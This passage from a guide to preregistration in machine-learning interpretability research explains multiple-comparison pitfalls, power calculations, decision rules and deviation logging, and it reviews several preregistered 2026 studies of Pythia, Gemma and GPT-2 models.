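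The post hoc finding in the fourth row has a p-value of 7.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is too small for any plausible number of hidden comparisons to explain. But the finding is confounded, because the ordinary texts were also longer and contained a different mix of active and inactive passages. The position cue may therefore not be the reason for their lower scores, and correcting for multiple testing would not remove this confounding. The last row also has a problem of interpretation. OpenAI's files list each neuron's most active passages first, so the rule works, but GPT-4 was never given that order and can't have used it.

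Chen dealt well with the data already seen in the pilot by repeating the comparison without those 40 neurons. Jev still did better on 232 of the other 360. The list of registered analyses also includes one that Chen never ran, which would have used a newer language model as the simulator. Chen plans to release the registrations when the paper is published, and until then outsiders can't check their dates.

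### Reporting a post hoc finding

Here is how the researcher could mislead readers about layer 9 without writing a single wrong number. The figures in both versions are invented.

> Late training removes grammatical information from the middle layers of Pythia-160M. Between steps 10,000 and 143,000, part-of-speech probe accuracy at layer 9 fell by 2.6 points. The drop was consistent across all three seeds (paired t-test, p = 0.006).

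The p-value is correct for a layer chosen in advance. Multiplied by twelve, for the layers she looked at, it becomes 0.076. The first sentence also turns one layer of three models into a general fact about training. An honest version takes more space:

> In an exploratory analysis, we compared part-of-speech probes at steps 10,000 and 143,000 at all twelve layers of Pythia-160M, seeds 1 to 3. Accuracy fell most at layer 9, by 2.9, 2.2 and 2.7 points. The next largest average change was 0.6 points, at layer 4. We chose layer 9 after seeing these results, so the average fall of 2.6 points is probably too high. A permutation test over all layers gives p = 0.25, the lowest value possible with three runs. We then compared steps 20,000 and 130,000, which we had not yet looked at, and found an average fall of 1.8 points. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points under all 16 specifications that we considered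 defensible, but these all use the same three runs. Probes trained to predict random labels assigned to words lost 0.3 points. We logged all 31 analyses, including four that we dropped. We have not measured probe accuracy in seeds 4 to 9, so those seeds could be used to test whether the fall occurs in other runs.

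## Planning a preregistered follow-up

The researcher has reported a fall in probe accuracy at layer 9 of Pythia-160M, based on seeds 1 to 3. To find out whether the fall is more than a quirk of those three runs, she needs evidence other than the results that suggested it. She also needs a preregistration, a dated plan that fixes beforehand how she will collect and judge that evidence. Most of the work is in writing the plan, since the measurements may take only an afternoon.

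### Choosing the fresh evidence

The quickest option is to run the same checkpoints on new sentences, taken from fiction instead of news, which takes a few minutes. If the fall disappears, it depended on the original sentences and the researcher can stop there. If it remains, it isn't specific to news, but she has still studied only three models.

She can use seeds 4 to 9 to test whether the fall occurs in other runs of the same recipe, provided nobody on her team has looked at them. Van der Wal and colleagues published probing results for the suite, but their probes combined all the layers, so the curves don't show what happens at layer 9. She excludes seed 0 because her colleague told her about his plot. She also excludes the six extra 160M runs that vary only the data order or only the initial weights, because they aren't fully independent of one another. Those that vary only the data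 order, for example, all start from the same weights.

Runs trained after the plan is registered give the cleanest evidence, because nobody could have looked at them when choosing the comparisons. They also take the most compute. By the same arithmetic as before, one run of Pythia-160M takes about 770 A100-hours, so six take about 4,600.

Testing another suite, such as OLMo, would show whether the fall depends on Pythia's recipe, but she first has to decide which layer and step match those in her hypothesis. Layer 9 of 12 might correspond to layer 24 of the 32 in OLMo-2-7B. Step 20,000 could be matched by number of tokens or by fraction of the run. If she decides after seeing the curves, the comparison is post hoc again. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because she may have chosen the wrong layer or step.

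For this finding, it makes sense to try new sentences first, then seeds 4 to 9, and to train new models only if the fall still appears in both tests.

### Checking that the seeds are unused

A program that accidentally reuses a seed may recreate a model the researcher has already seen. Lee (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*, took unusual care to avoid this. The study simulated small memories, each a random linear network generated from seeds. Lee kept the networks fixed and trained only a simple readout and the direction along which an input enters. Lee predicted that training would find a different direction if the task depended on an input from a different moment.

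The first test of this used 16 networks that Lee had already run at a reduced budget during development, and Lee had seen summaries of the results. Lee therefore calls it a "pre-specified validation" and not a blind test, although the original thresholds had not changed. To get a blind test, Lee repeated the design on 16 new networks, numbered 16 to 31. Before any training, a program compared the new run's 560 seeds with 910 seeds reserved by the first study and 595 from earlier draws of the second. It also compared digests of the networks themselves, and found no overlap in either check.

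The run still failed, and all 32 of its cells (16 networks in two versions each) were invalid. The freshness check was supposed to demonstrate that it could detect a used seed, but Lee had written that demonstration to work only for networks 0 to 15, so it could never succeed on the new block. The registered rules discarded every cell with incomplete checks, and the program did this before writing any results, so Lee learned nothing about the outcome. Lee then corrected the check, tested it only on networks that were already used, and decided in advance that a second invalid run would end the attempt. The rerun produced 32 valid cells, and the prediction held in all 16 networks.

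The fault was in the test of the alarm, and there is no sign that any seed had been used before. But a freshness check that always reports "no overlap" looks the same as one that works. If the researcher's loading script compares each checkpoint's digest with a list of files the team has opened, she can test it in a minute by giving it a checkpoint from seed 1 and making sure that the script rejects it.

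### What to write down

Her plan might look like this (the details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis and direction | Part-of-speech accuracy at the output of layer 9 falls between steps 20,000 and 130,000 |
| Eligible runs | Pythia-160M seeds 4 to 9, at the listed commits and digests |
| Exclusions | Any run with a faulty file at either step; none because of probe accuracy or training loss |
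| Metric | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on one fixed set of held-out words, averaged over runs |
| Smallest effect of interest | 1 point |
| Decision rule | Support, failure or no verdict, by the 95% interval |
| Stopping rule | Analyse all eligible runs once, and add none |
| Already known | Seeds 1 to 3 fell by 1.8 points on average between these steps |

The direction matters because a rise at layer 9 would have been just as easy to explain afterwards. So does the metric, since the same data can look like a success or a failure depending on which one is used. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) describe a study of how widely posts spread on social media. Predicting whether a post would get at least 10 re-posts gave an accuracy close to 100%, mostly because few posts get that many. When the same data and model were used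 to predict the number of re-posts, they explained only about 35% of the variation.

The smallest effect of interest should be larger than the differences the measurement produces when there is no effect. Fischetti (2026), in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, measured such differences while studying what happens when a training program takes four consecutive steps on each batch of data instead of one. Besides the ordinary runs and the runs with repeated batches, Fischetti trained a third set that should behave just like the ordinary runs. The true ratio between this third set and the ordinary runs is therefore 1, and any scatter around it is noise. The scatter was about 3% at the smallest batch size and 6% at the largest, so the study could not support a claim of a 2% effect. The researcher could estimate noise in a similar way by training the probe several times on the same activations,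 though this captures only the probe's share of it.

Exclusion rules need a trial run before they are registered. Fischetti registered a rule excluding any condition whose best learning rate was at the edge of the range tried. In the final stage, each condition had only two rates left, so the best one was always at an edge and the rule would have excluded every condition. He applied it instead to the earlier stage, where four rates were tried, and it excluded none.

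A probe has to be trained before it can be tested, so some choices come up partway through the study. Hofman and colleagues suggest registering in two steps. The first comes before any training and covers the question, data, metric and baselines. The second comes before anyone opens the test set. They allow people to explore the data before the first step, but not its relation to the outcome. The researcher may therefore check file sizes and configurations in seeds 4 to 9, but not fit any probes to them. She can tune the probe's settings on seeds 1 to 3 and then freeze them.

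*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that includes the exact checkpoint hash, the number format, the exact wording of every prompt and a history of pilot tests. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one isn't wrong, but readers should know about it, because the researcher may have chosen that prompt for giving the expected answer.

Preregistration may be worth the trouble even when an experiment is cheap and anybody who doubts the result can download the weights and try other layers, prompts and metrics the same day. Such checks should expose a fragile finding quickly, but Vaccaro argues that low cost makes the problem worse. The expense of recruiting people stops a psychologist from trying a thousand versions of an experiment, while a researcher who pays a few cents per attempt has no such limit. She tested language models for anchoring,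 the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, in 2,430 versions of the same experiment. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong shifts away from the number. A paper could have reported only several models with matching results, and readers would not have known how many others differed.

Unexamined training runs are scarce, and once a researcher has explored seeds 4 to 9, she can no longer treat their checkpoints as unseen data. The objection to preregistration is stronger for questions about prompts, because new material is very easy to produce. For those questions, running every sensible version and publishing all the results may do more good than preregistering one version.

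### A decision rule with room for no verdict

Many plans state only what will count as success, which leaves the author free to call any other result "suggestive". Fischetti's registered rule has three outcomes. A model usually needs more steps to reach a given loss when batches are repeated, and the hypothesis was that this penalty shrinks as batches get larger. The hypothesis counts as supported if the p-value is below 0.05 and the penalty at a batch size of 512 is at most half of that at 32. It counts as refuted if the confidence interval rules out a halving. Anything else is inconclusive, and he committed to publishing an inconclusive result just as prominently. He also required the decision to stay the same when he moved the target loss slightly up or down.

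The researcher can build a similar rule from her smallest effect of interest, 1 point. She counts the result as support if the whole 95% interval is above zero and the average fall is at least 1 point. It is a failure if the whole interval is below 1 point, and otherwise she has no verdict. With invented results:

| Average fall (points) | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.3 | Support |
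| 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.8 | Failure |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Failure: there is a fall, but it is too small |
| 1.2 | −0.3 to 2.7 | No verdict |

Under a simple significance test, the third row would have been a success and the fourth would have looked like a refutation.

Before registering the rule, she should make sure that every verdict can actually occur. If the fall varies between runs with standard deviation $s$, the interval from six runs is

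$$\text{average} \pm 2.57\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{6}} \approx \text{average} \pm 1.05\,s.$$

If $s$ is 1 point and there is no real fall, the top of the interval will be above 1 point about half the time, and the result will be inconclusive even though her hypothesis is wrong. If $s$ is 2 points, she will hardly ever be able to refute it. She would need to add runs or raise the smallest effect she tests for.

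Some registered rules can't fail. Lee admits that several items in the first study's decision rule were algebraic identities, which would have come out right whatever the training did. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) describes a similar case in a planned study of whether an AI agent goes back to its old behaviour when someone restores its original description of itself. In one condition, the program restores the description and clears the agent's memory. The model then receives exactly the same input as in the control condition, so the two conditions can differ only by random sampling, and a rule requiring a small difference passes automatically. Tallam noticed this and plans to use another comparison to decide the result. Running the decision script on made-up data, including data in which the hypothesis is false, will usually expose such a rule.

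### How many seeds

Suppose the fall turns up again in seeds 4 to 9, and the researcher now suspects that it happens because the learning rate declines late in training. Testing this takes two groups of new runs, one with the usual schedule and one with a constant learning rate. Call the difference between the groups $\delta$ and the standard deviation between runs $\sigma$. With $n$ runs in each group, the measured difference has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect the difference 80% of the time, $\delta$ has to be $1.96 + 0.84$ standard errors. The first number is the significance threshold. The second is there because a normally distributed measurement comes out more than 0.84 standard errors too low only 20% of the time. Writing $d = \delta/\sigma$ and solving for $n$ gives

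$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}.$$

If a small pilot showed a difference of 1.5 standard deviations, $n$ is $15.68/2.25 \approx 7$ runs per group. An effect she noticed in a pilot will probably be smaller in the follow-up. If the true difference is half as big, $n$ is $15.68/0.5625 \approx 28$, because halving $d$ quadruples $n$. With only seven runs per group, she would detect the smaller effect about one time in four.

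Both figures are slightly too low because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known. She has to estimate it from the same few runs, which requires a *t*-test with a higher threshold. A common correction adds $1.96^2/4$, or about one run per group, which raises the figures to 8 and 29 runs per group. The correction matters most for small groups. With seven runs per group, the chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 standard deviations is 73%, not 80%. At 770 A100-hours per run, the plan for the large effect needs about 12,000 hours and the plan for the small one about 45,000. Before running either plan, she should find out whether a 14M model shows the same effect.

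A comparison within each run, such as early against late, needs fewer runs. The factor of 2 drops out of the formula, and $\sigma$ becomes the standard deviation of the change. Six seeds are then enough to detect an average change of about 1.4 standard deviations, but three runs are too few to estimate that standard deviation well. The falls in seeds 1 to 3 between steps 10,000 and 143,000 were 2.9, 2.2 and 2.7 points. Their standard deviation is only 0.36 points, but the upper end of its 95% interval is about 2.3. Six seeds seem plenty if the true value is near 0.36, but if it is near 2.3, her result would probably be inconclusive.

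Repeated measurements of the same model don't increase the sample size. Lee's rerun involved 320 training runs but only 16 independent networks, and Lee treats the sample size as 16.

She also has to specify in the plan when she will stop adding runs. If she trains runs in five equal batches, tests after each one and stops at the first significant result, her false positive rate rises from the nominal 5% to about 14%. The simplest rule is to fix the number of runs and test once. If she can't predict the variation, she can add runs based on how much the results scatter, not on whether they are significant. Fischetti planned to add seeds up to a limit of eight, and to report the study as inconclusive rather than negative if the scatter was still too large.

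### Dating the plan

The easiest way to date a plan is to commit it to the project's own Git repository. If the results appear in a later commit, readers can see that the plan was committed first, unless the author has changed the dates or rewritten the history. Readers also cannot tell whether the author had already run the analysis before committing the plan.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge these limits in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a question can be answered, and committed a decision rule before each analysis. For 13 rules, they list the times of the commit and the first result. The gap was about half an hour or less in 11 cases, and in one case both happened within the same minute. They say the code was often ready before the rule was written. They write that their record "establishes order, not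 independence". They also disclose that they changed one rule before its run and looked at one output before fixing the details of a scoring rule.

A gap of one minute doesn't prove that anybody peeked, but readers have to trust the authors that nobody did, since finished code that takes a minute to run could have run the day before. A private repository is even weaker evidence. Tallam describes a pilot as preregistered because its README contained the rule before the run, but the repository was private when the paper appeared, so outsiders couldn't check the commits. The script that decided the outcome also applied a weaker rule than the one in the README. Tallam discloses this, and both rules gave the same answer, but they could have given different ones. Registering the script together with the text would be safer.

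A registry such as OSF or AsPredicted stores a dated copy of the plan, which authors can publish straight away or keep private until the paper is ready. Fischetti registered on OSF and also used OpenTimestamps, a free service that anchors a document's hash in the Bitcoin blockchain. Anyone with the document can then check that it existed by a certain date without trusting either the author or OSF. Someone using only hashes could time-stamp ten contradictory plans and publish only the one that matched the results, which would be hard to hide if all ten were public entries in a registry.

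None of these dates shows what the author knew. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023), a dialogue about the pros and cons, gives an imagined example in which the physician Hippocrates has two hypotheses to test on ten wounded soldiers. He examines the soldiers, sees that only one hypothesis fits, and registers that one. The date on his plan is genuine, but his paper reports a successful prediction and omits the other hypothesis. Requiring registration before data collection would address this, but it would allow only one registered study per dataset, and most papers in the field use datasets that already exist.

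This objection applies fully to a published checkpoint suite, because downloads leave no public trace. Her record of prior knowledge helps a little, because anyone hiding earlier results would have to lie rather than just leave them out, and fewer people are willing to lie. If that isn't enough, she can train new runs after the registration date, or have a colleague outside the project train them and keep the weights until the plan is public. How much proof she needs depends on the claim. For a small fall at layer 9, a public registration and an honest list of known results should be enough.

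### Logging deviations

A preregistered study nearly always departs from its plan in some way. Fischetti's confirmatory study was to have 144 training runs. On 16 August 2026 he looked at the main result with three seeds, before raising the number to eight. On 4 September, while drafting the paper, he looked again with 106 runs finished. He reports both looks in the main text, along with what they changed. The second prompted two additional experiments, which he registered separately before running them. He says that neither look changed a rule of the main analysis, and that he computed the test for that analysis only once, on the complete set of runs.

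The first look at the results is more of a concern than the second. If he had planned to stop at three seeds if the result was significant and otherwise continue to eight, the false-positive rate would have been roughly 8% instead of 5%. The registered reason for adding seeds was statistical power, which is much less of a problem, but readers need to know about the look to ask whether significance influenced the decision. After the second look, six of the 38 remaining runs were moved to a different type of graphics card. This was decided before any of the six started, and each comparison stayed on a single card, so it's hard to see how the change could have favoured the hypothesis.

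A useful entry in the log gives the date, the original plan, the change, the reason and the results known at the time. It also says which way the change moves the result. Here is an invented one for layer 9:

> 12 November. We planned to use step 130,000 of every run. For seed 7 we will use step 129,000 instead, because the files for the two steps have the same digest. When we made this change, we had no probe results for seeds 4 to 9. We don't know how it will affect the result, but the effect is probably very small. We will also report the average without seed 7, as the plan's exclusion rule requires.

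The last sentence is the most important, because it lets readers compare the planned analysis with the changed one. A registered rule required Fischetti to lower the models' target loss at two batch sizes, but he noticed that this moved the result towards his hypothesis. His main test therefore uses the original target, and he gives the adjusted figure beside it. Kamiński and colleagues found that one of their own rules wrongly compared a corrected quantity with an uncorrected one. They report both that the rule held in all six models and that only four passed a like-for-like comparison.

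Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, argues that this kind of flexibility defeats one purpose of preregistration, which is to let others judge how severe a test was. For the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a hypothesis has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. That probability depends on the whole procedure, including what the researcher would have done with other data. If the procedure lets the researcher deviate from the plan when the data seem to call for it, she would deviate an unknown number of times over many imagined repetitions. This raises the error rate by an unknown amount, so readers know no more about it than if she had never preregistered.

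The layer 9 study supports his point. Suppose the rule is that accuracy must fall in all six runs, which happens by chance in 1 case out of 64. If she may drop one odd-looking run after seeing the results, and always drops the one where accuracy rose, the chance becomes 7 in 64. The true chance is somewhere between the two, but nobody can say where, because she would only sometimes find a reason to drop that run.

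But this affects only the analysis in which she dropped a run. If she also reports all six runs, as planned, the figure of 1 in 64 still applies to that result. She can also write rules in advance for deviations she can foresee. Fischetti's main test uses logarithms, which don't exist for negative numbers, so the plan already contained a substitute and the condition for using it. Replacing a duplicated file still needs no correction, because she would have done it whatever the results. Rubin's argument does apply to papers that register one analysis and report only another. Readers of such a paper can see that something changed, but they can't work out the error rate of the reported analysis.

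He also argues that preregistration is beside the point for Karl Popper's idea of severity, which compares how probable the evidence $e$ is with and without the hypothesis $h$, given background knowledge $b$:

$$\text{severity} = \frac{p(e \mid h, b)}{p(e \mid b)}.$$

The likelihood ratio divides the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. It doesn't depend on when or why someone chose the hypothesis, so a registered prediction can still be worthless. If a researcher registers that probe accuracy will rise between step 0 and step 143,000, everyone expects this whether or not her hypothesis is true, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the rise provides almost no evidence. A fall at layer 9 in all six runs has a probability of 1/64 if rises and falls are equally likely. If the hypothesis makes that result 80% likely, the ratio is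 about 51.

For the original three seeds, though, the same formula gives a ratio of up to 8 whether she predicted layer 9 or picked it from twelve layers after seeing the results. As the earlier calculation showed, at least one of twelve independent layers would fall in all three seeds 80% of the time. Popper relied on other scientists to catch such mistakes by criticising the theory and testing it again. That works if someone can get fresh runs and repeats the test, but until then readers need to know how she chose the layer.

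### When to register

A more practical worry is that registration makes researchers timid. Søgaard and colleagues cite a study of multilingual BERT, an early language model. The study found that knowledge carries over between languages with different scripts, and most easily between languages with similar grammar. The researchers could hardly have listed those findings in advance, or even known which properties of the languages would matter. If reviewers come to treat registration as a sign of quality, supervisors will steer students towards safe predictions. People may also defend a prediction more stubbornly after announcing it in public.

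Researchers don't have to register exploratory work, however. They register a follow-up afterwards, and only for the few findings that seem worth the effort. Søgaard and colleagues also want researchers to be able to reclassify a study as exploratory when it turns up something more interesting than the original question. In their example, Ann expects one training technique to win, finds that another does better and publishes that. Bob sticks to his prediction and searches for datasets until he finds three that support it. If Ann can openly relabel her study as exploratory, she has less reason to search for favourable datasets as Bob did.

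They would require registration only for confirmatory work where a false result could do real harm, as in medicine or law. They argue that elsewhere experiments are quick to repeat and the field corrects its mistakes easily, but concede that this is less true of training large language models. In interpretability, a wrong claim about layer 9 of a small model does little harm. A false positive in the research is far more serious if a company wants to rely on a probe to detect when a deployed model lies, and writing and registering a plan is then worth the few days it takes.

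## How the predictions of preregistered interpretability studies fared

Four interpretability studies from 2026 fixed their predictions or comparisons in advance and reported how they turned out. Two used published weights for at least some of their measurements, while the other two used only models their authors had trained. Readers can also infer from the published numbers what each study's authors could have claimed if they had chosen the comparison after seeing the results, though nothing suggests that they considered making such claims.

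### A grammar rule that models learn and then lose

After "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she". Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and found that it learned this rule and then lost it. At step 925 it preferred "she" to "he" in 94% of test sentences with a girl's name, but by about step 3,500 it did so in almost none. It still got sentences like "Tom cried because" right, and the mix of training data had not changed. "He" is more common than "she" in the corpus as a whole, and the model's general preference for "he" had overtaken the rule. (Grokking is the opposite surprise, when a model suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training examples.)

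For their main test, they trained this small model on two corpora, using three amounts of data from each and three seeds per amount. One corpus was TinyStories, a set of simple stories in which "she" often follows a girl's name. The other was web text, where they found far less support for the rule. They predicted that the rule would persist in every TinyStories run and disappear on the full web corpus. It persisted in all nine TinyStories runs and in none of the nine web runs, and their three other predictions about these runs also held. But the web results are less clear-cut than the paper's summary suggests. The paper's table of individual outcomes classes six web runs as unstable, meaning that accuracy was still changing when training stopped, two as never having learned the rule, and only one as having learned it and then settled on "he".

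They also gave the same test sentences to published checkpoints of OLMo-1B and five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B. This part is a true reanalysis because it needed no training. Two of its four registered predictions passed and two failed. They correctly predicted that smaller models would lose more of the rule, with a rank correlation of 0.894 across the five Pythia sizes. Five models give this value if the two smallest are in the predicted order and the other three tie, which fits their remark that the collapse is gone by 410M. Ranks like these would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 20. Each size also has only one run, so the test would be worth repeating on the PolyPythias seeds at 70M, 160M and 410M.

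The other success was a secondary prediction about reflexive pronouns such as "herself". The two failures were a prediction of how far Pythia-70M would fall, which missed by 0.008, and a census of borderline cases.

Altogether they registered 42 predictions:

| Subject | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New runs on two corpora | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Public Pythia and OLMo checkpoints | 2 | 2 | 0 |
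| Word counts as a predictor of survival | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Measurements inside the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Removing the rule's support | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Restoring its support | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A second rule, "a" or "an" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New kinds of test sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **22** | **12** | **8** |

Li and Sreedhar treat a prediction as unscoreable if the experiment failed a validity check that they had registered. In one experiment, they changed 64.5% of the supporting "she"s in TinyStories to "he". The rule disappeared in all three runs, as predicted, but two of the runs also got worse at unrelated grammar. They therefore discarded the result, although it would have counted in their favour.

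The most informative failures came from attempts to restore the rule. When the researchers changed every supporting "she" in TinyStories, all three runs lost the rule. They expected that adding sentences with girls' names and "she" to the web corpus would restore it, but no run recovered, even at up to three times the density that sustains the rule in TinyStories. One run preferred "she" again in 92% of test sentences but failed the control with boys' names, presumably because it now wrote "she" too readily. Scarcity can't explain the failure, because at the density matching TinyStories, "she" was the first pronoun after the added names about 3,565 times as often as "he", compared with 7.9 times in TinyStories.

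They then suspected that part of the dose had come too late, and registered an amendment predicting that the full dose would work if the model received it before the collapse. The full dose still did not work. One run scored 100% during the dose but lost the rule afterwards.

The paper's main claim, that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore, comes from predictions that failed. The failure is a confirmatory result, because the researchers had specified beforehand what would count as a failure. Their explanation, that the rules a model keeps are fixed early, is a new hypothesis.

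Two of the 22 successes were predictions that a tiny dose and a late dose would not restore the rule. No dose restored it, so both predictions would have come true even if the reasoning behind them was wrong.

Li and Sreedhar registered a way of using word frequency to count the evidence for and against each rule, along with two predictions that the ratio would show which rules survive. Both predictions failed. The program searched only for names that form a single token, and it found no girls' names in web text. Afterwards they tried a simpler count of adjacent words. Its ratio was below 1 for the two rules that had collapsed (0.46 and 0.50) and above 1 for all the others. If they had chosen their count only after seeing the results, they could have reported that a rule survives when the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it, and readers would not have known about the count that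 failed.

Instead, they left this idea for a later test on seeds 1042 to 1044. They had trained 18 runs with these seeds, using about 8 GPU-hours, but had not evaluated or plotted any of them at the time of submission. They have registered two predictions and plan to score each once. This is the same arrangement as keeping seeds 4 to 9 closed in the layer 9 example, except that nobody else could have downloaded these weights first.

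### Less holonomy where both features are active

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested whether a model's internal geometry is more curved along directions that carry meaning. Holonomy is a way to detect curvature from within a surface. If you carry an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it and back to the pole, without turning the arrow, it comes back rotated by 90 degrees. On a flat sheet, it would come back unchanged.

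The model was Gemma 2 2B, whose weights Google has published. Richards traced tiny loops in the space of its layer-12 activations and let the next layer's response define what counts as a length or an angle. The measure is the rotation $\theta$ picked up along the loop, divided by the area $A$ inside it:

$$H = \frac{|\theta|}{A}.$$

Each loop lies in a plane defined by two directions, for which Richards used features from a published sparse autoencoder. In an "active" plane, both features respond to the text at that point, while in a "mixed" plane only one does. Richards predicted that active planes would have at least 25% more holonomy than mixed ones, a difference of at least 0.223 in the natural logarithm.

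Before looking at any of the experiment's measurements, Richards fixed the hypotheses, the threshold, the analysis and a sample of 390 text passages. The prediction would be corroborated if the whole 95% interval was above 0.223, falsified if it was all below, and inconclusive if it included 0.223. A fourth verdict, "undefined", covered comparisons that the data couldn't support. Richards corrected the design once, because a variance used to plan the sample size came from the wrong place in the model. The correction used only passages reserved for piloting.

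The difference was −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149. Active planes had about 26% less holonomy than mixed ones, so the prediction was falsified. A precise estimate of zero would also have falsified the prediction, so the evidence for a reversal is that the interval excludes zero. Richards calls the difference "materially" negative, but the interval includes −0.223, so the same rule applied in the other direction would give an inconclusive verdict.

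One of the two other hypotheses was a rival explanation, that holonomy simply grows with the size of the activation within the plane. It was falsified too. The other predicted that holonomy would rise from random planes to mixed ones to active ones. It was left undecided because the activations in random planes were too small to match with those in the other two types.

The meaning of the reversal is unclear. The active planes used the strongest usable pair of features, so they differ from mixed planes in strength as well as in meaning. Carrying a frame around the loop also stretched and skewed it, which makes it harder to interpret the result as a pure rotation. In a check after the main analysis, differences in this distortion accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap between active and mixed planes. The 390 passages give a precise estimate for one layer of one model, but they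 can't show whether other models behave the same way.

Without a registered prediction, the paper could have reported that active features lie in the flattest part of the model's geometry. That result would have been easy to explain, since a trained network might well respond most smoothly along the directions it uses most. Richards mentions this as one of several possible explanations. The statistical evidence would still have been strong, because the estimate is about four standard errors below zero and choosing the direction afterwards only doubles the p-value. But readers would have taken the result as support for an idea about meaning and geometry, without knowing that the idea being tested had predicted the opposite.

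### Three verdicts on fluid-flow models

Modgil's three studies of small fluid-flow networks used the locked test sets described earlier. For the second and third studies, Modgil also committed the SHA-256 digest of every checkpoint before the evaluation script opened the data. This prevents anyone from seeing a disappointing score, retraining the model and replacing the file unnoticed. The checkpoints are public, so readers can compare the digests. The first study lacks this protection because it identified its models only by run name.

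The script opened each test set once. In the third study, one model's success might have been due to a correction step. Rerunning the model on the test data without that step would have settled the question, but Modgil used exploration data instead to avoid opening the test data again.

| Registered claim | Required | Found | Verdict on the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network trained to predict the flow organises its internal state around physical quantities | Three criteria, judged against an untrained network | None met | Not supported |
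| Networks that redraw the flow make its overall swirl prominent in their slowest-changing directions | Correlation of at least 0.70 with either kind of output | 0.86 and 0.80, against 0.38 untrained | Partially supported |
| A common regulariser makes the swirl less prominent | A drop of at least 0.20 with either kind of output | 0.34 and 0.15 | (same study) |
| A redesigned network has one direction that controls the flow's strength and another that controls its shape | Both directions in at least 4 of 5 new seeds | 3 of 5 | Partially supported |

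In the second study, the outcome depended on which seeds Modgil tested. The three seeds from the exploratory phase would have passed the regulariser test on the same sealed data, with a drop of 0.26. Three new seeds gave a drop of 0.15 and failed. Three seeds are too few for a precise estimate in either case, but the new ones weren't used to form the hypothesis. The regulariser also made the networks about 25 times worse at redrawing the flow, which may partly explain the drop, and testing new seeds can't remove this confound.

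Several claims kept their confirmatory status. Networks that redraw the flow make the swirl prominent. All eight trained models in the third study had a direction that controls the flow's strength, and none of the six control models had one that controls the flow's shape. But the finding behind the paper's title, *Readable Is Not Steerable*, is labelled exploratory. While measuring older models, Modgil found a direction that predicted the flow's shape almost perfectly (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99), but pushing along it hardly changed the output. Modgil had not predicted this, so citing it as a preregistered result would be inaccurate.

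Modgil used two rules for finding the direction that controls shape. Each worked in three of the five seeds, but not the same three. If a seed counts as a success when either rule works, all five seeds succeed and none of the controls do. Modgil reports this as post hoc and gives it no weight in the verdict, since it allows every seed two attempts. A paper that chose this combined rule after seeing the results, and presented it as its method, could have reported a perfect score and would have looked far more convincing.

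### One passage in 2.5 billion tokens

To measure what a single training example does to a finished model, someone has to train the model twice, with and without it. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this with GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters. They trained 32, four for each of eight seeds. The four runs of a seed had identical weights up to step 199, which they confirmed with digests. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch in three of the four runs. The new row contained one of three passages of 194 tokens:

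- a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour
- a made-up account of a Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington
- random characters

The fourth run, the twin, kept its original data.

They registered one main comparison, between the made-up and the true passage. Its measure was the loss barrier between a run that saw the passage and its twin. To find it, they blended the two sets of final weights, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, in 21 proportions and measured the loss $L$ of each blend on text that neither model had seen. The barrier is the largest amount by which a blend does worse than the weighted average of the two originals:

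$$\max_{\alpha}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_a+\alpha\theta_b\big)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_a)-\alpha L(\theta_b)\Big].$$

If the barrier is low, the two models are probably variants of the same solution.

All 32 runs used the code at commit d52a2b8. A table compares every decision with that commit and gives the date, the file and usually the lines where the researchers recorded it. They fixed the outcome measure and the main comparison on 3 August 2026. On 8 August they decided not to correct for multiple tests, since there was only one, and cut the planned conditions from seven to four, which also removed a registered secondary comparison. Dropping three conditions after seeing the results could have hidden failures, but if the dates are right, none of the 32 runs existed when the researchers made the cut.

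The barrier differed by 0.0068 between the two passages (p = 0.509). The design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.032, about a fifth of the average barrier of 0.148, so it can't rule out smaller effects. Speck and Shepard don't predict a direction, so a null result doesn't contradict them.

The description of the comparison did change after the results. The preregistration described it as true against false, but the paper describes it as a contrast between a subject that occurs in the training data and one that doesn't. Nicol's full name appears there four times, and Harrington's never does. The paper discloses the change, and the older records still call the passages "fluent-true" and "fluent-false". With only one passage of each kind, the experiment can't distinguish between the two descriptions.

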